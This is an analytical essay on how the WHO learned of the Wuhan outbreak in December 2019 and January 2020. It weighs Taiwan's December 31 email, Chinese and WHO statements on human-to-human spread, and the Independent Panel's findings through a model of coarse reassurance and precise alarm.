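Some Wuhan doctors suspected by late December that the disease was contagious. On December 27, respiratory specialist Zhang Jixian reported that three members of one family had the same illness. The same day, a commercial laboratory told another hospital that its patient had a new coronavirus, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. A coronavirus also causes SARS, which killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. China had waited more than two months to report that outbreak.

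On December 30, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices, and both leaked online within minutes. The business news service Yicai confirmed them the next morning by calling the commission's public hotline. A machine translation of its story soon appeared on ProMED, a US-based service that collects reports of outbreaks. Early that afternoon the commission published a notice, which Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2019) summarised as reporting 27 cases, seven of them serious, and no obvious spread between people.

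The WHO heard about the outbreak that day, but not from the Chinese government. According to its chronology (WHO, 2020), its China office found the notice on the commission's website and its monitoring system picked up the ProMED post. The WHO's first outbreak notice had said that the office "was informed", but not by whom. Dawn reports that the WHO later changed its account to make clear that the alert came from its own office. The source matters because a notice on a city's website isn't the notification that the regulations require.

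The WHO asked China for information on January 1 and again on January 2, and Chinese officials answered on January 3. Whether China met the 24-hour limit for a first reply depends on when the WHO formally requested verification. Mike Ryan, the WHO's head of emergencies, dated that request to January 1. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which conducted a review requested by the WHO's members, dates it to January 3 in its main report, *COVID-19* (2021).

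The table shows what each party said about spread between people, which other governments most needed to know.

| Date | Who spoke, and to whom | What they said about spread between people |
|---|---|---|
| December 31 | Wuhan's health commission, to the public | Nothing obvious so far |
| December 31 | Taiwan, to the WHO | Nothing explicit, but patients were in isolation |
| January 5 | Wuhan's health commission, to the public | No "clear evidence" |
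| January 5 | The WHO, to the public | No evidence of "significant" spread, citing Chinese investigators |
| January 13–14 | A national health official, to visiting experts from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao | Limited spread "cannot be excluded" |
| January 14 | The WHO, on Twitter | Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" |
| January 14 | A WHO expert, at a press briefing | Limited spread was "certainly possible" |
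| January 15 | Wuhan's health commission, to the public | No clear evidence; limited spread possible, sustained spread unlikely |
| January 19 | The WHO's regional office, on Twitter | Evidence of limited spread |
| January 20 | Zhong Nanshan, head of a national expert group, to the public | Confirmed, with medical staff among the infected |
| January 30 | The WHO's director-general, to the world | An international emergency, with spread between people in four other countries |

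### What Taiwan's email said

China claims Taiwan and opposes its membership of the WHO. On December 31, Taiwan's disease control agency, the Taiwan CDC, nevertheless emailed the WHO office that handles reports under the regulations. The agency wrote that news reports indicated at least seven cases of "atypical pneumonia" in Wuhan. It added that the authorities there did not believe the disease was SARS, that laboratories were still examining samples, and that "cases have been isolated for treatment". It asked the WHO for any relevant information.

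The Taiwan CDC set out Taiwan's argument in April 2020 in *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020). People in China commonly use "atypical pneumonia" to mean SARS, which spreads between people, and doctors isolate patients who may be contagious. The agency argues that any public health professional could therefore see "a real possibility" of spread between people. It didn't say so directly because Taiwan had no cases of its own to confirm it. The health minister, Chen Shih-chung, added that a firm statement would have been misleading (Taipei Times, 2020).

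The WHO says the email contained no such warning. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that Taiwan "didn't report any human-to-human transmission" and was only asking for clarification, according to the Third World Network. Ryan said the email contained nothing new about the outbreak, according to CIDRAP's *WHO pushes back on accusations as COVID-19 remakes Ramadan*. The WHO also called the email one of dozens of similar enquiries, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Director General Rebuts United States Criticism Regarding WHO Role In Pandemic*.

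The WHO is right that the email doesn't mention spread between people, and neither of Taiwan's two clues was strong. A hospital may isolate patients with an unknown pneumonia as a precaution. Suppose, with invented figures, that a WHO official thought there was a 30% chance that the disease was contagious, and that hospitals would isolate patients 95% of the time if it was and 70% of the time if it wasn't. On reading the word "isolated", the official should then have raised that estimate to about 37%.

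The WHO had the same clue from China, since Wuhan's own notice mentioned isolation. On January 5, the WHO reported publicly that all the patients were in isolation and that it had found no evidence of significant spread. If isolation had been an unmistakable signal, every government that read this report would have received it.

"Atypical pneumonia" was an even weaker clue. The phrase could work as a code for SARS only if both sides knew the code, and the WHO uses the same phrase in its chronology without implying SARS. The email also passed on the Wuhan authorities' view that the disease wasn't SARS.

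American politicians made stronger claims than Taiwan did. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Timeline of the CCP's Coronavirus Cover-up* (2020), written by Republican staff, states that Taiwan told the WHO that Chinese medical staff were falling ill. Taiwan's email to the WHO does not mention sick medical staff. The Institute for China-America Studies' *Viral Mistruths* (2021) rejects the claim that Taiwan reported evidence of person-to-person spread.

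Taiwan was already concerned when it sent the email, and its actions revealed more of that concern than the email did. That same day, it began screening passengers from Wuhan before they left their planes. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) confirms that by January 1, Taiwan and Hong Kong had both announced plans to screen travellers.

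### Was the email unsure, cautious or relaying news?

It was probably all three. The email attributes its facts to the news, and a log from Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare records that the Taiwan CDC had learned of the cases from online sources. The agency had no patients, samples or contacts in Wuhan's hospitals. It also had reason to be cautious, because a false alarm about a Chinese outbreak would have embarrassed it and annoyed Beijing.

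But an unsure sender can still state its suspicion, so long as it also says how unsure it is. Chen's objection applies to a firm statement that the disease was spreading between people, whereas the email could have said that it might be. Following the earlier checklist for wording a warning, Taiwan might have written:

1. "We have seen news reports of at least seven cases. We have no evidence of our own."
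2. "Because the patients are in isolation and the reports remind us of SARS, we think the disease may spread between people, but we can't confirm it."
3. "We are not withholding any other information."
4. "We are screening passengers from Wuhan from today. Please ask China whether any relatives or medical staff have fallen ill."

The last question would have been the most useful part. Three members of one family and some medical staff were already ill. China might not have answered truthfully, but a false answer to a specific question would have been harder to excuse later as vagueness.

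### Which claims anyone could check

| Claim | Who could check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan had a cluster of unexplained pneumonia | A reporter with a telephone | December 31 |
| The disease wasn't SARS | Chinese laboratories, then foreign ones | By about January 2 in China; from January 11 abroad |
| There was no clear evidence of spread between people | Wuhan's doctors, or experts who visited them | Late December for the doctors; January 13–14 for Taiwan's experts; January 20–21 for the WHO's |
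| No medical staff had caught the disease | Wuhan's hospitals | From December, but outsiders had to wait until January 20 |
| There were no new cases after January 3 | Chinese laboratories, once they had tests | From about January 10; outsiders could only estimate |

The claim that an outbreak existed was therefore unverifiable for only a few hours. The claim that the disease could spread between people remained unverifiable for about three weeks, because outsiders needed hospital records or a visit to check it, and China controlled access to both. The US government offered to send disease experts on January 4 and 6, but no American team went.

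The virus's genome sequence helped laboratories identify the virus and develop tests, but it couldn't show whether nurses were catching the disease. In January 2024, a committee of the US House of Representatives released documents showing that a researcher in Beijing had submitted a nearly complete genome to an American database on December 28, 2019, two weeks before anyone published one. The database didn't release it because the submission lacked some technical details. The documents suggest that at least one Chinese institute knew a good deal about the virus before Taiwan wrote its email, but they don't show that anyone there knew how easily it spread.

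Outsiders could also test the official case count against cases abroad. Wuhan's total stayed at 41 from January 11 to January 16. On January 17, researchers at Imperial College London used three cases detected abroad and air travel figures to estimate that about 1,700 people in Wuhan had fallen ill by January 12. The range of uncertainty was wide, but even its lower end was about ten times the official count.

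### What each party stood to gain

China had a reason to want other countries to respond mildly, because they might otherwise restrict travel and trade. But the Chinese public would suffer most if Wuhan took too few precautions, so the national government also had a strong interest in getting the local response right. Local officials had more immediate political concerns. The health commission published no updates during the city's annual political congress, which met from January 6 to January 10. During the provincial congress that followed, it published daily updates but reported no new infections until the meeting closed.

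Taiwan stood to gain from a stronger response because the virus could arrive on any flight from Wuhan. But a needless scare would have hurt its own travel and trade, so it had little reason to exaggerate in December. By April it had another motive, since an ignored warning would strengthen its argument for a place in the WHO.

The WHO needed China's cooperation to learn anything about the patients, and the regulations discouraged unnecessary travel restrictions. In April it had a separate reason to defend its conduct, because President Trump was threatening to withhold its funding. The United States said it was "deeply disturbed" that the WHO had withheld Taiwan's information (AFP, 2020). American officials could deflect criticism of their own response by blaming China and the WHO.

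The April accounts therefore deserve less weight than the documents from December and January. Nobody who wrote or read the December 31 email knew that the disease would cause a pandemic, or that the email's wording would decide who took the blame.

### Three alerts from one source

The Independent Panel describes three routes by which the WHO learned of the outbreak on December 31: Taiwan's email, the ProMED post and the Wuhan commission's public notice. The first two relayed news reports about the commission's leaked notices, and the third came from the commission itself, so they count as one source for cross-checking. They made it more certain that the commission had found a cluster, but added almost no evidence about whether the disease was contagious.

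Most observers with separate evidence were in Wuhan, and officials discouraged them from speaking. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, told former classmates on December 30 that there were seven confirmed SARS cases. The laboratory report he sent with the message had mistaken the new virus for SARS, but his warning was right about the kind of danger. Police reprimanded him on January 3. The same day, the national health commission reportedly ordered institutions not to publish anything about the disease, so silence from doctors under such orders was not evidence that they had seen nothing.

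Repetition also made China's reassurances look better supported than they were. On January 5, the WHO cited Chinese investigators as saying that no medical staff had been infected. A week later, WHO's *Novel Coronavirus* (2020) stated without attribution that there was "no infection among healthcare workers". A reader could easily have taken this as the WHO's own finding, although the WHO hadn't yet visited Wuhan.

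Taiwan's experts provided a second assessment after visiting a Wuhan hospital on January 13 and 14, where a national official told them that limited spread between people couldn't be excluded. One of the experts recalled thinking that this meant "human-to-human transmission absolutely". He was right to take into account China's motive to play down the danger.

### Could the WHO have mediated?

The WHO was badly placed to be a neutral mediator of the kind described earlier. It had its own preferences, it published much of what it heard, and it followed no rule set in advance for what to say after each report. It also needed permission from one side, China, to check anything. China agreed on January 15 to let WHO staff visit Wuhan, and they arrived on January 20, the day China confirmed that the disease was spreading between people.

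Meanwhile, in a January 9 statement, the WHO (2020) praised China's "strong public health capacities" while noting that how the virus spread needed further investigation. Three days later, it said it was "reassured" by the quality of the Chinese investigation. Such praise may have helped the WHO get access, but it also made it harder for other governments to tell what the WHO really thought.

By Taiwan's account, the WHO answered its December email with a short message saying that it had forwarded the information to experts. The WHO could still have raised Taiwan's concerns with Beijing. But Taiwan had no seat at the WHO, which left it poorly placed to press for an answer, and the WHO had little to gain by offending China over a news summary.

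The WHO could have been bolder without taking sides. On January 14, its expert Maria Van Kerkhove told reporters that limited human-to-human transmission was possible. The same day, the WHO tweeted that Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence" of such transmission. Both statements were defensible, but most people saw only the tweet.

### What the Independent Panel concluded

The Independent Panel treats Taiwan's email as a request for further information and doesn't describe it as a warning of spread between people. It criticises the WHO for how it used evidence that everybody had. A new respiratory disease had appeared, and experience suggested that it would probably be contagious. The panel thinks the WHO could have told governments to assume it was contagious until the evidence showed otherwise.

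That advice makes the dispute over the email much less important. A government that adopts the panel's rule would already be screening travellers and protecting its medical staff, so it wouldn't need to interpret "isolated for treatment".

The panel's interim report also criticized China, saying Chinese authorities could have acted "more forcefully" in January, according to the Taipei Times (2021). The final companion report says that information about the cases wasn't available quickly enough and that some duties to share it are too vague.

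The deadlines were loose, since the regulations allow 48 hours to assess an urgent event before the 24-hour limit for reporting it begins. Wuhan alerted Beijing on December 31, so on a generous count China's first answer to the WHO, on January 3, arrived just in time. China could meet the deadline without mentioning the family cluster.

The panel also criticized the WHO's alarm system, under which the director-general can declare an international emergency or not, with nothing in between. The committee that advises him split evenly on January 23, partly because some members thought there was too little information for an all-or-nothing decision. The panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria on January 22, eight days before the declaration. An intermediate level might have let the committee issue a useful warning that week.

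Even the strongest warning had little effect. The panel calls February 2020 "a lost month", in which most governments waited to see what would happen. By then China had confirmed the spread and shut down transport in Wuhan, a costly signal that anyone could see. Better warnings in early January would have given governments more time, but many might have wasted it.

### Was the reassurance as coarse as the model predicts?

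In the standard model, a sender that wants a muted response gives precise alarms and coarse reassurances. Wuhan's statements about spread fit this quite well. The official line was "no clear evidence" on January 5, when doctors had seen a family fall ill together, and still on January 15, when a patient at one hospital had begun infecting medical staff, eventually 14 of them. The phrase covered very different situations. National health officials were franker in a closed conference call on January 14, when they warned colleagues of a major public health event, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*. The public alarm did not come until January 20, but it was specific and true.

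Other statements fit the model badly. Senders in the model are vague but truthful, whereas the claim that no medical staff had caught the disease and the impression that nobody had fallen ill after January 3 were both exact and false. These look more like the slanted claims in Kartik's model, or like concealment or ignorance.

Uncertainty could have produced much of the same wording. The panel found that the evidence of spread wasn't definitive in December, and Wuhan had no reliable test until about January 10. An honest official with a few suspicious cases might well have written "no clear evidence". Until January 15, though, Wuhan's public notices expressed doubt only about the bad news, which suggests motive, because an unsure sender should doubt good news as well. But scientists often wait for proof before announcing a danger, and the WHO used the same phrase without having the same motive.

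Bureaucracy is another explanation. The model has one sender that knows how severe the hazard is, but in China doctors reported to hospitals, hospitals to district and city agencies, and the city to the province and Beijing. Each level could delay or soften the news. Wuhan's mayor later said that the law prevented him from releasing information without permission from above. The national leadership may have learned of the danger late, or known and stayed quiet, and we can't tell which from the public record. The reprimands and gaps in reporting are better evidence of local suppression than of a plan made in Beijing, although the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020) says a cover-up is "beyond doubt".

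One case can't confirm the model, particularly one studied because it ended in disaster. A better test would use several years of outbreak notices sent to the WHO, including the many about outbreaks that ended without serious harm. If the model is right, countries with the most to lose from travel and trade restrictions would use the same reassuring phrases for outbreaks of very different severity, and their rare alarms would nearly always be justified.
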